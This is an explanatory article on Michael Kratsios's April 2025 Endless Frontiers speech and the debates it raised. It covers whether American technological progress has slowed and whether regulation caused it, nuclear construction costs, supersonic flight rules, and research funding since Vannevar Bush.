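# Michael Kratsios's April 2025 Endless Frontiers speech on American science and technology policy

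## The speech, its setting and its argument

On 14 April 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), gave a speech titled "The Golden Age of American Innovation" at the Endless Frontiers Retreat, a private gathering in Austin, Texas. It was his first public speech since the Senate confirmed him three weeks earlier. Kratsios argued that American technological progress had slowed over the past fifty years and that Americans had brought the slowdown on themselves. He said the government should promote American technology at home and abroad while protecting it from rivals, above all China. The White House posted the text as *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025), with the note "as prepared for delivery".

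### Kratsios and his office

Kratsios came to the job from investing and politics, not science. He earned a degree in political science at Princeton, worked for the investor Peter Thiel at Thiel Capital, and joined the White House in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer. For a time he was the de facto head of OSTP, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Michael Kratsios to lead White House tech office* (2025). He became US chief technology officer in 2019 and was acting head of the Pentagon's research and engineering office from 2020. During the Biden years he was managing director of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. The Senate confirmed him on 25 March 2025 by 74 votes to 25, and the Senate Press Gallery (2025) counted twenty Democrats and one independent among those in favour.

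Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the earlier White House arrangements for science advice. Its director advises the president, coordinates research policy across the agencies and helps the budget office review their spending plans. The office funds no research itself. Its 2023 budget was $7.96 million, according to Blevins (2023), *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. Kratsios has put federal research and development spending at $150 billion to $170 billion a year, roughly 20,000 times that budget. He told the newsletter Statecraft (2025) that no part of the president's executive office has a budget "to really do anything".

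The office's power lies in calling meetings. If the president wants commercial drone deliveries, for example, OSTP brings the aviation regulator and the Department of Homeland Security to the White House to settle their differences and agree on a policy. Kratsios is also assistant to the president for science and technology, a separate title that can bring closer access to the president and that the OSTP director did not have in Trump's first term. Even so, nearly everything he proposed in Austin depended on Congress for money, regulators for rules or the Commerce Department for export controls.

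### The president's letter

The day after the confirmation vote, Trump set Kratsios three questions in a letter explicitly modelled on one from President Franklin Roosevelt to his science adviser, Vannevar Bush (*Letter to Michael Kratsios*, 2025). Roosevelt's letter, which SCSP's *A New Endless Frontier* (2026) says he signed on 17 November 1944, asked how the country should organise science in peacetime. Bush answered in 1945 with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the report behind much of the later American system of publicly funded research. Trump credited Bush's report with laying the groundwork for the partnership of government, industry and universities, and told Kratsios he was giving him the same kind of task.

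Trump first asked how the United States could stay ahead of every rival in "critical and emerging technologies", and gave three examples: artificial intelligence, quantum information science and nuclear technology. He then asked how to revitalise American science, with less paperwork for researchers and new ways of funding them. Last, he asked how to make sure scientific and technological progress led to economic growth and better lives for all Americans. He gave instructions with the first two questions, but under the third he mostly listed what his first administration had done.

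The Austin speech chiefly answers the first question. Kratsios called leadership in critical and emerging technologies "our first assignment". In a May 2025 conversation, published as the Milken Institute's *AI's Horizon* (2025), he said the "promote and protect" agenda from Austin belonged to the first question. He tied the second to "restoring the scientific ethic", by which he meant keeping politics out of research, and the third to adopting new technology and training workers. His formal answer to the president, the report *Science: A New Golden Age*, followed in July 2026.

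### The retreat

The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, launched the retreat through its China Strategy Initiative, with Baylor, Rice, Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin as partners. The sponsors included 8VC, America's Frontier Fund and Overmatch Ventures, which back defence technology companies. More than two hundred people came by invitation, including officials from the Trump, Biden, Obama and Bush administrations, members of Congress, scientists, founders and investors. Axios' *The future of U.S. security is today taking shape in Texas* (2025) reported that Kratsios's address was the only part on the record.

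*Unleashing American Innovation* is the hosts' own account, by Michael Froman, the Council's president, and Rush Doshi, who runs its China initiative and co-chairs the retreat. They explained that the retreat's name is a homage to Bush and that its purpose was to rebuild American strength at a time of competition with China. Over three days, the guests worked in twenty groups on subjects such as arms production, industrial capacity and supply chains. Doshi said the two parties agreed on China, but that disputes over tariffs on allies and cuts to scientific research put this consensus at risk. Froman and Doshi also called Kratsios's address the administration's first technology policy speech, which is slightly generous, since Vice President Vance had spoken on AI in Paris in February.

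Kratsios spoke outdoors at sunset to a crowd that Mathews (2025) described as friendly in *Trump's tech and science policy chief*. Less than an hour earlier, the Department of Education had frozen $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard. Kratsios did not mention the freeze, and the venture capitalist who interviewed him on stage afterwards did not ask about it.

### The argument

Kratsios began by saying that the twentieth century was the American Century because the United States led in science and technology, and he cited atomic power, the race to the moon and the internet. None of this was inevitable, he argued, because progress takes effort and a collective decision to pursue it. A new golden age therefore "is only possible if we choose it". He contrasted this with the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy of very strictly guarding a short list of sensitive technologies. In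 his view, government had a duty to extend the country's lead as well as protect it.

Kratsios then compared the United States of the early 1970s with that of 2025. By the end of 1972 the country had 30 working nuclear plants, 55 under construction and more than 80 planned or on order. Astronauts walked on the moon that year, and five years earlier the X-15 rocket plane had set a speed record of Mach 6.7. In the thirty years before the speech, Americans had built three commercial reactors and closed ten. Nobody had returned to the moon, the X-15's record still stood, the Concorde had been retired and passenger planes flew more slowly than before. He added that Americans spend almost twice as much on health care as people in comparable countries and have the lowest life expectancy among them, though this doesn't compare the country with its own past. He acknowledged progress in large language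 models, rockets and satellites, but said that "something has gone wrong."

His explanation opens with the sentence "Stagnation was a choice." The main cause he offered was regulation. He said that well-meant rules from the 1970s had become a ratchet, making it harder and harder to build. He also blamed a loss of ambition and cheap labour, saying that immigration and offshore production had let companies avoid the work of raising productivity through technology. The word "choice" matters because policy can reverse a slowdown that policy caused, but changing the rules would do much less if the easier discoveries had simply run out. Kratsios did not discuss that second possibility. He presented the decline alongside the regulations without spelling out the connection between them.

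He then made his broadest claim, that a civilisation must choose between technology and debt. He seems to have meant that a country can either raise its standard of living by getting more out of the same labour and materials, or consume more now and leave later generations to pay. He said America had repeatedly chosen debt, but he gave no figures and did not say whose debt he meant.

The programme followed, in two halves. To promote American technology, the government had three tasks:

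- Spend public research money more creatively. Kratsios suggested prizes, fast and flexible grants, and advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product at a set price if someone manages to develop it.
- Remove regulations that hold back energy and transport, including supersonic aircraft, high-speed rail and flying cars, and use federal resources to test new technologies.
- Buy American technology early, and help companies sell the "American tech stack" abroad. At the Milken Institute he explained the phrase, for AI, as the chips, the models and the applications that run on them.

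The tasks for protection were also three:

- Guard intellectual property and research, with tighter limits on foreign access to sensitive data and more oversight of international collaborators.
- Keep rival nations out of American and allied infrastructure and supply chains, and bring more critical manufacturing back to the United States.
- Enforce "strict and simple" export controls, together with rules that oblige sellers to know who their customers are, so that the most advanced technology stays out of Chinese hands.

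The programme is more interventionist than Kratsios's attack on regulation would suggest. The government he described steers research towards national priorities, acts as an early customer, offers incentives to manufacturers and polices exports. The two halves of the programme also conflict in places, because a country that wants the whole world to use its technology has to decide which buyers to refuse. Kratsios presented them as complementary, and a few weeks later he insisted that neither would work without the other.

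He ended by urging the audience to act in both politics and technology, arguing that both shaped the world. Many builders and discoverers, faced with burdensome regulation and "the circus of election cycles", had withdrawn from politics, he said, but they could not afford to.

The delivered speech seems to have stayed very close to the text. Quotations in The Washington Times (2025) differ from it by a word here and there, such as "that race" for "this race" and "this nation" for "the nation". Mathews also heard remarks about research that are not in the text. Kratsios complained that an application to the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, can take a year. In the conversation after the speech, he said that people do not stress often enough how important universities are to early-stage research.

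### What the text leaves out

Kratsios never names Vannevar Bush in the prepared text, although Trump's letter mentions him and the retreat's name recalls his 1945 report. Kratsios refers to the report only by echoing its title, with "endless frontiers" near the beginning and "the endless frontier" as the closing words. He quotes Trump's sentence that the triumphs of the last century "did not happen by chance" but stops before the next sentence of the letter, which introduces Roosevelt and Bush. He did name Bush in later appearances, including the testimony of July 2026 published by the House Science Committee (2026).

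Kratsios spent about a paragraph on research funding. He named no sums, new programmes or deadlines, and did not mention the cuts to research that the administration was already making. He referred to universities only as "academia", a partner alongside the private sector. AI was less prominent than his later work might suggest. He used the abbreviation three times, always in a list with other technologies or industries, and mentioned large language models once in passing. He based far more of his argument on nuclear power and aircraft.

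### "Time and space"

The speech's most widely repeated line, "Our technologies permit us to manipulate time and space", had little to do with its programme. Kratsios said it after the passage on regulation, having just told his audience that the country was capable of much more. He explained the metaphor in the next sentence, saying that technologies "leave distance annihilated, cause things to grow, and improve productivity". In other words, they shorten journeys, speed up messages and get more from the same work. He returned to the image at the end of the speech, with discoveries that would "bend time and space".

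Some people online took this as an admission that the government had secret technology, perhaps of alien origin. NDTV's *Can US Manipulate Space And Time?* (2025) reported that the line had gone viral by 18 April. Futurism treated it as a literal claim and called it "absolutely bonkers". The White House had issued no clarification when SlashGear's *The Trump Admin Claims US Tech Can 'Manipulate Time And Space'* appeared. That article cited the Harvard physicist Avi Loeb, who pointed out that noticeable distortions of space and time require an enormous mass in a small volume, and that scientists would have noticed if the United States had produced one.

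The phrase is an old stock expression. West, in *Kratsios*, a thread on the debunking forum Metabunk, found an 1844 report that Samuel Morse's telegraph had "completely annihilated" time and space. Other contributors traced the wording to a 1727 satire by Alexander Pope, in which lovers beg the gods to annihilate time and space, and found an 1830 newspaper that called it a fashionable figure of speech. Kratsios's next sentence is about distance, so there is no good reason to read his line as anything other than this figure of speech.

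On 18 October 2025, an interviewer for Statecraft asked Kratsios, not very seriously, whether the government was hiding wormhole technology. Kratsios did not take up the question. He called the speech one of the most exciting of the term, said that it had "set the foundation" for technology policy, and described its main subject as technological stagnation. He said it was "an absolute tragedy" how far progress had slowed "in the world of atoms", meaning physical things as opposed to software. That is a fair description of the speech, which presents the slowdown as the reason for all of his proposals.

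In Austin, Kratsios talked mainly about reactors, aircraft and trains. In an October 2026 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for the *New York Times*, he made the wider claim that science itself was slowing down. Donovan (2026) replied in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* that the evidence for a slowdown was "relatively weak".

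## Did American progress slow, and was regulation the cause?

Kratsios based his case on the stagnation thesis, the claim that technological progress outside computing has slowed since about the 1970s. The economist Tyler Cowen argued for it in a 2011 book, and Peter Thiel, Kratsios's former employer, has argued for it for years. In Austin, Kratsios added that regulation and cheap labour had caused the slowdown, so different choices would end it. But progress may have slowed for reasons that had little to do with regulation, and a rule can be bad without having held back the whole economy.

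### The historical examples

Most of the examples in the speech are accurate, but Kratsios was wrong to say that three reactors had been built and ten closed in thirty years. Four entered service: Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee in 1996, Watts Bar 2 in 2016, and Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Thirteen closed between 2013 and 2022 alone. Neither error weakens his point much. Construction of both Watts Bar units began in the 1970s, so the Vogtle pair are the only reactors that Americans both started and finished in those thirty years. His figures for 1972 come from near the peak of the nuclear boom, and utilities later cancelled many of the plants then on order.

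Kratsios was right about the moon and about the X-15, though the X-15's speed record is only for crewed, powered aircraft, and spacecraft go much faster. Health is a weaker example. The countries he compared with the United States use much the same drugs and machines, so the gap in spending and life expectancy is poor evidence that technology has stagnated. In his report to the president, *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), he noted that the average American lives more than ten years longer than in 1945 and that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half since their peak. Life expectancy stopped rising steadily only in the mid-2010s, some forty years after the regulations he blames.

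Energy exports fit the argument worst. Kratsios said the rules of the 1970s had hampered the country's ability to become a net energy exporter, but it became one in 2019 with most of those rules still in place. His 2026 report calls the United States the world's largest oil and gas producer. New drilling methods, which are a physical technology, made both possible.

Kratsios also left out some of the fastest progress of recent decades, making no mention of solar cells or batteries. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argued for the stagnation thesis in a newspaper column. He wrote that the Boeing 747 and the Concorde appeared within seventy years of the Wright brothers' first flight, and that half a century later a modern airliner differs only subtly from a 747. But he also pointed out that utility-scale solar cells became 88 percent cheaper between 2009 and 2024, that lithium-ion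 batteries became 97 percent cheaper between 1991 and 2021, and that SpaceX had cut the cost of putting a satellite in orbit by a factor of ten.

### Measuring the slowdown

Examples can be chosen to support either answer, so economists usually start with productivity. Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3 percent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, then by about 1.5 percent a year until the mid-1990s. Growth rose to around 3 percent during the computer and internet boom and fell back to roughly 1.5 percent after about 2005. Productivity also depends on schooling, investment and the mix of industries, so it is only a rough measure of technological progress. Still, productivity growth did fall at about the time Kratsios says progress slowed.

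Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research it takes to keep growth going. They started from a simple identity:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers climbs, each researcher must be contributing less to it. Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law. Chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a processor about every two years since 1971, or around 35 percent growth a year. Bloom and colleagues added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold by 2014 while growth stayed at around 35 percent, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, or by 6.8 percent a year. Other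 ways of counting the industry's spending gave falls of 8-fold to 26-fold.

They found much the same elsewhere:

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

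There were exceptions. When they added research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity for cotton rose slightly.

Chip density kept growing at the same pace because companies spent more, so Bloom and colleagues showed that progress had become more expensive, not that it had slowed. The safety and environmental rules of the 1970s also seem unlikely to have caused much of the added expense, since chip research was hardly their main target.

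A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* thought it odd to measure progress by percentage growth. By that writer's count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its starting level. The writer argued that the next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so nobody should be surprised that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But living standards are also usually judged by percentage growth, so the increase in research effort matters under either title.

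Kratsios used these results in his 2026 report to argue for changing how the government funds research. He added the example of drug development, where the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen roughly eighty-fold since 1950. Researchers call this "Eroom's law", after "Moore" spelled backwards.

### Are discoveries less disruptive?

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked at the character of new work instead of its cost. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later researchers cited them. For a given paper, they took the works of the next five years that cited either the paper or anything in its reference list, and calculated:

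CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's score is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. Scores are close to 1 for a paper that makes earlier work obsolete, because people stop citing what came before it, and lower, down to −1, for a paper that builds on earlier work. The average score fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010 in the physical sciences, and from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010 for drug and medical patents.

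In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that missing references distort this measure. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers with a score of 1 out of the original charts, though they were still counted in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank a good deal for patents. They then checked 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. They think the measured decline mostly reflects improvements in the databases.

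Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that much of the problem was in their critics' own data, a fifth of which was not research and included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. When they reran their analysis with the correction Holst and colleagues had proposed, the disruptiveness score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, about the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

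The decline is probably real, but it looks much smaller than the original charts suggested. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, and the large majority report a decline, including some that compare the wording of patents or the features of cars instead of using citations. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its five authors, so it is not an independent assessment. It also lists exceptions, such as AI research after 2014, and one large study that found almost no trend between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for other factors. Another listed study found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Science may be producing as many breakthroughs as before, among many more ordinary papers.

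The timing also fits poorly with Kratsios's argument about regulation. Disruptiveness fell fastest early in the period, which for papers began in 1945, long before the regulations of the 1970s.

Donovan considers the evidence for a scientific slowdown "relatively weak" and accepted the slowdown only for the sake of argument. Even if it were real, he wrote, it would be happening in a mostly private system, because the private sector supplies three of every four research dollars. Businesses now fund a third of the country's basic research, up from 19 percent in 2000. His description of the evidence is fair for the citation data but seems too harsh for the rising cost of research, which Bloom and colleagues found in nearly every case they examined.

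### Why reactors became expensive

Kratsios called regulation "the greatest obstacle to limitless energy in this country". Nuclear construction is a good test of this claim because its cost records are detailed enough to separate some of the causes.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues analysed five decades of American data in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). Plants begun after 1970 overran their estimated costs by 241 percent on average, excluding interest. Costs rose as builders repeated each of the four standard designs the researchers could follow, although engineers expect repetition to make a design cheaper.

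Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings on the site. The modelled reactor design stayed the same throughout. In 1988, Department of Energy officials trying to explain the rise cited the spread of safety rules and standards. They said it led designers to keep changing plans, crews to redo finished work, managers to worry about inspections, and morale to fall. This fits Kratsios's picture of a ratchet fairly well.

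Eash-Gates and colleagues then took one component, the steel and concrete containment building around the reactor, and divided up the increase in its cost from 1976 to 2017:

- About 30 percent came from safety compliance that slowed work on site, including supervision by government inspectors.
- About 30 percent came from research and development, mainly a new Westinghouse design with a much thicker steel shell.
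- The remaining 40 percent or so came from construction work getting less efficient for other reasons, such as crews waiting for tools and materials.

The 30 percent attributed to safety compliance understates the effect of regulation. Westinghouse changed its design partly for safety, and rules can hurt morale and disrupt schedules in ways that nobody records as compliance costs. The containment building is also only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so these shares may not apply to the rest of the plant.

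Bad management was a large part of the problem, though. According to one set of interviews, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing materials, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. At Vogtle and VC Summer, a South Carolina project that its owners abandoned in 2017 after spending $9 billion, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rate assumed in industry guidelines.

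Demand also mattered. Americans used about 7 percent more electricity each year until 1973. Growth then slowed sharply, leaving utilities with orders for plants they no longer needed. More recently, cheap natural gas and falling prices for renewable power have pushed existing reactors towards early closure.

Finland and France have had similar overruns on recent reactors, while builders in China, Japan and South Korea have generally finished reactors faster than the world median since 1990. High costs are therefore not inherent in the technology. Regulation was a major cause of high costs in the United States, perhaps the biggest in the 1970s and 1980s, but lighter rules alone would not make builders better at managing construction.

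### Easy discoveries and cheap labour

Mukunda offers a rival explanation in which policy matters much less. He accepts that bad policy has crippled growth in many areas, especially housing, but he also thinks, following Cowen, that scientists have already picked the "low-hanging fruit", such as penicillin and the jet engine. He adds that inventors turned to digital products because these face fewer physical limits, and that a few technology companies formed lasting monopolies. He thinks the administration is throwing away the chance of a recovery by cutting research.

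Kratsios answered this view in his 2026 report. He accepted that a slowdown in mature fields may be inevitable, but replied that people have often thought a field was exhausted just before it took off. One of Max Planck's professors told him that physics was nearly complete, and Planck's work then led to quantum mechanics. Kratsios argued that scientists had only lacked the tools to make the remaining discoveries.

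That is a reasonable answer for any one field, but Bloom and colleagues had considered it for the economy as a whole. If new fields had kept replacing declining ones at the old rate, overall research productivity should not have fallen, but they found that it fell 41-fold. A new tool could still reverse the decline, and Kratsios expects AI to do so. But his historical account does not show that regulation caused the decline.

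Some evidence supports Kratsios on cheap labour. When the United States ended the bracero programme in 1964, farmers lost about half a million seasonal workers from Mexico. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found in 2018 that farmers responded by using more machinery where it existed and growing less of some crops where it did not. The wages of American farm workers did not rise. So a labour shortage can speed up the adoption of existing machines, though domestic workers may gain little.

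Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle found in 2010 that immigrants to the United States also patent at about twice the rate of people born there, mostly because more of them hold science and engineering degrees. According to Kratsios's own report, people on temporary visas made up around half of the new doctoral graduates in computer science and mathematics who had firm plans in 2024. He treats this as a dependence that sidelines American students. But admitting fewer of them would leave the country with fewer researchers, at least for some years, and Bloom and colleagues found that progress already requires more researchers every decade. Kratsios did not distinguish between farm workers and engineers in the speech, but the evidence points in opposite directions for the two groups.

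### What the government changed

Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. They set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050 and directed the Department of Energy to aim for three new test reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The department authorises these reactors itself, so they don't need an ordinary commercial licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It chose 11 projects in August 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

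The companies beat the target. The Department of Energy announced the first success, by Antares Nuclear at Idaho National Laboratory, and Valar Atomics followed in June 2026. Aalo Atomics was the fourth to meet the deadline, according to Patel's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). Patel's *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (2026) reports that Oklo's Texas reactor came fifth, in August, and was the first of the five on private land.

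Four new reactors in little more than a year is very fast by recent American standards, which supports Kratsios's view that the approval process had been a barrier. It does not yet show that the reactors can supply cheap power. Antares and Valar both ran zero-power tests, in which a reactor sustains a chain reaction but produces no electricity and almost no heat (World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) describes Valar's). The harder task is to build full-sized plants on budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a step towards that in October 2026, with a rule that lets companies use data from government-authorised test reactors when they apply for commercial licences, as Patel explained in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (2026).

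Supersonic flight is a simpler case, because the government banned it outright. The Federal Aviation Administration prohibited civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, after people said in surveys that they worried about the noise (Maharishi, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, 2026). In June 2025, Trump ordered the agency to lift the ban. On 30 June 2026, it proposed a replacement that would allow these flights if the aircraft met a noise standard. The ban was still in force at that point, and the order gives the agency until mid-2027 to make noise standards final (Daleo, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*, 2026).

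A noise standard makes more sense than a speed limit if engineers can build quieter supersonic aircraft, and NASA is testing one that produces a soft thump instead of a boom, according to Rowe (2026), in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*. The ban very likely discouraged companies from trying to build them sooner. But it never applied over the Atlantic, where the Concorde flew for 27 years, burning a great deal of fuel to carry about a hundred passengers at a time. Airlines flying supersonic jets across the United States will still need enough passengers willing to pay the fares.

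## Research funding and the legacy of Vannevar Bush

Kratsios blamed regulation for most of the slowdown, but he also wanted the government to spend its research money differently. The system he set out to change grew from a report that Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, sent to President Truman in July 1945. Kratsios has kept Bush's case for public funding but abandoned much of the protection Bush wanted scientists to have from their funders.

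### What Bush proposed

*Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) described basic research as work "performed without thought of practical ends". It produces general knowledge, which applied researchers use to solve particular problems. Bush argued that new industries depend on this knowledge, but that companies will pay for too little basic research because nobody can predict which projects will be useful. Americans had also relied on discoveries made in Europe, which the war had devastated.

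Bush proposed that the federal government fund research, mainly in universities and research institutes, where scientists faced the least pressure for quick results. Between 1930 and 1940, research spending by industry and government more than doubled to $309 million, nearly all of it for applied research. Spending by universities and colleges grew only from $20 million to $31 million.

Bush wanted a new agency, the National Research Foundation, to distribute the money under five conditions:

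- Funding should be stable, with commitments of five years or longer.
- The people in charge should understand research, and the president should choose them for that alone.
- The agency should pay outside organisations and run no laboratories itself.
- Universities and institutes should control their own policy and staff, and the method and scope of their research.
- The agency should answer to the president and Congress.

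He called the fourth condition "of the utmost importance". Progress, he wrote, comes from "free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice".

Later writers reduced Bush's report to the linear model, a one-way path from basic research to applied research to products. Bush did write that new products rest on principles discovered "in the purest realms of science". But he also wanted the agency he proposed to fund long-range military research, asked for clearer tax rules for industrial laboratories, and credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in time.

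### What Congress created

Bush had a rival in Harley Kilgore, a New Deal senator from West Virginia who had been proposing a science agency since 1942. According to Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation*, Kilgore wanted the agency to also fund applied research and the social sciences, spread its money around the country and answer to elected officials. Bush wanted it to fund the best scientists wherever they worked, under a part-time board of mostly scientists who would choose the director. Congress passed a bill along Bush's lines in 1947, but Truman vetoed it, objecting that the agency would be "divorced from control by the people".

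The law that finally created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 let the president appoint the director and the 24 board members. By then other agencies had taken over much of the work Bush had in mind. The Atomic Energy Commission had nuclear research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had medicine, and the Navy was funding university science through its own office. Blevins (2020), in *NSF and postwar US science*, notes that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for 90 percent of federal research and development spending in 1949–50. Bush had suggested $33.5 million for his agency's first year, but Congress gave the NSF $225,000 to set itself up and then $3.5 million for its first year of grants. The NSF did follow the spirit of Bush's plan in relying on outside scientists to judge which proposals deserved money.

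Donovan uses this history to dispute Kratsios's account of the American model. In his October 2026 interview with Tyler Cowen, Kratsios said that under this model the government funds basic research at universities and companies then commercialise it. Donovan replies that most federal research money has never been spent that way. When spending peaked in the late 1960s, the overwhelming majority went on development, such as building rockets. The government's own laboratories still devote 74 percent of their research budgets to development and less than 10 percent to basic research. Other federal scientists have long worked directly for the public, by making accurate maps or helping farmers through droughts.

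Donovan is right about federal spending as a whole, but Kratsios's description fits the NSF and much of the NIH reasonably well. His reforms would change these agencies most.

### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

In Austin, Kratsios called for funding "that makes clear what our national priorities are", and named AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and semiconductors. The prizes and advance market commitments he suggested differ from ordinary grants mainly in that the researcher or company, rather than the funder, bears the cost of failure.

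Suppose the government wants a vaccine for a cattle disease. Developing one costs $20 million and has a one in four chance of success.

- With a grant, the government pays the $20 million in advance. If the vaccine fails, taxpayers have lost the money and the developer has lost nothing.
- With a prize, the government offers $100 million for a vaccine that works. The developer spends its own $20 million and loses all of it if the vaccine fails, while the government pays nothing.
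- With an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy 10 million doses at $15 each. If a dose costs $5 to make, a successful developer earns $100 million before development costs. It loses its $20 million if the vaccine fails, and it also bears the risk that doses cost more to make than it expected. The government bears the risk that it no longer needs the vaccine by the time it has to buy it.

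Companies will want to be paid for taking these risks. At odds of one in four, a prize below $80 million would not cover the developer's costs on average. With a $100 million prize, the government spends an average of $25 million per attempt, compared with $20 million for the grant, but it pays only for success. Several teams may compete for the same prize, which gives the government more attempts for its money, though a team with a working vaccine can then come second and get nothing.

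Prizes and purchase commitments work only if the government can say in advance what it wants and the developer has money to risk. They are a poor fit for a university laboratory studying something nobody understands yet. Kratsios conceded in his 2026 report to the president that they were "ill-suited for open-ended, curiosity-driven research". His best example of such incentives is a privately funded $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight, which led the competing teams to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

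Kratsios also wanted fast grants, which shorten the wait for funding but leave the risk of failure with the government. Mathews reported that Kratsios, on stage in Austin, pointed to the quick grants of the COVID-19 pandemic and said that the NSF's usual pace made little sense when AI was advancing so fast. His later report cites a private programme that decided in 48 hours on applications that took half an hour to write.

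Kratsios praised universities on stage and said the main task was to connect their early-stage research with the investors and builders who could commercialise it. This is very close to the linear model, which he rejected fifteen months later.

### The speech at the National Academy

Kratsios (2025) turned to science in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences*, delivered on 19 May 2025, five weeks after his Austin speech. This time he named Bush, called the 1945 report the "blueprint" for American research, and described universities and national laboratories as its "crown jewels".

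He then argued that science was producing "diminishing returns". Biomedical research budgets had soared since the 1990s, he said, while approvals of new drugs had flatlined or fallen. He concluded that spending more on the wrong things is far worse than spending less on the right ones. But rising costs can also be a reason to spend more, as they were for chip makers.

Kratsios largely agreed with Bush on the division of labour between public and private research. He thought the growth of private research would let agencies "refocus public funds on basic research and the national interest". Unlike Bush, he wanted to tie grants to "clear strategic targets", though he added that scientists still needed room to explore.

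Most of Kratsios's speech was about what he called Gold Standard Science, by which he meant research that other scientists can reproduce and that evidence could prove wrong. The research should also involve several disciplines and go through unbiased peer review. Researchers should be open about errors and uncertainty, treat negative results as useful, and have no conflicts of interest.

His main example was a 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease. Other researchers had failed to reproduce its results by 2012, but the journal did not retract it until December 2023, after more than 800 citations. The case shows how slowly science can correct itself. But the researcher was a biotech executive at the time, which makes the example awkward for Kratsios because he wants industry to play a larger part in research.

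Few scientists would object to the principles of Gold Standard Science. They have argued more about who should enforce them. In May 2025, Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to adopt the principles and putting political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations.

Kratsios also attacked diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as an "existential threat" to diversity of thought. He said that NASA had until recently required research proposals to include plans for "inclusion goals", and that diversity professionals had made up half of the panels that judged them. Bush would have agreed that scientific merit should decide who gets funding, but he also thought the country was wasting talent because few people without money could afford higher education. He backed a plan for 24,000 undergraduate scholarships so that ability, not "family fortune", would decide who became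 a scientist. Kratsios proposed nothing comparable in the speech, although his 2026 report recommends more graduate fellowships and apprenticeships.

### The 2026 report

In July 2026, Kratsios rejected the linear model, calling it "a simplification even then". He argued that practical problems often lead to basic discoveries, as when Louis Pasteur investigated why wine spoiled or Bell Labs developed the transistor. He concluded that universities were no longer the only home for the most innovative research, and that the government should "prioritize the individual scientist over legacy institutions".

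Much of his complaint is about paperwork and delay. The government added at least 270 requirements to research grants between 1991 and January 2025, and by one estimate scientists spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on administration. The average age of lead researchers on NIH grants rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. He also thinks that review panels favour whatever idea nobody dislikes. His main proposals were:

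- "Golden tickets", which let one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. A Danish foundation has tried them, and the NSF has begun a pilot.
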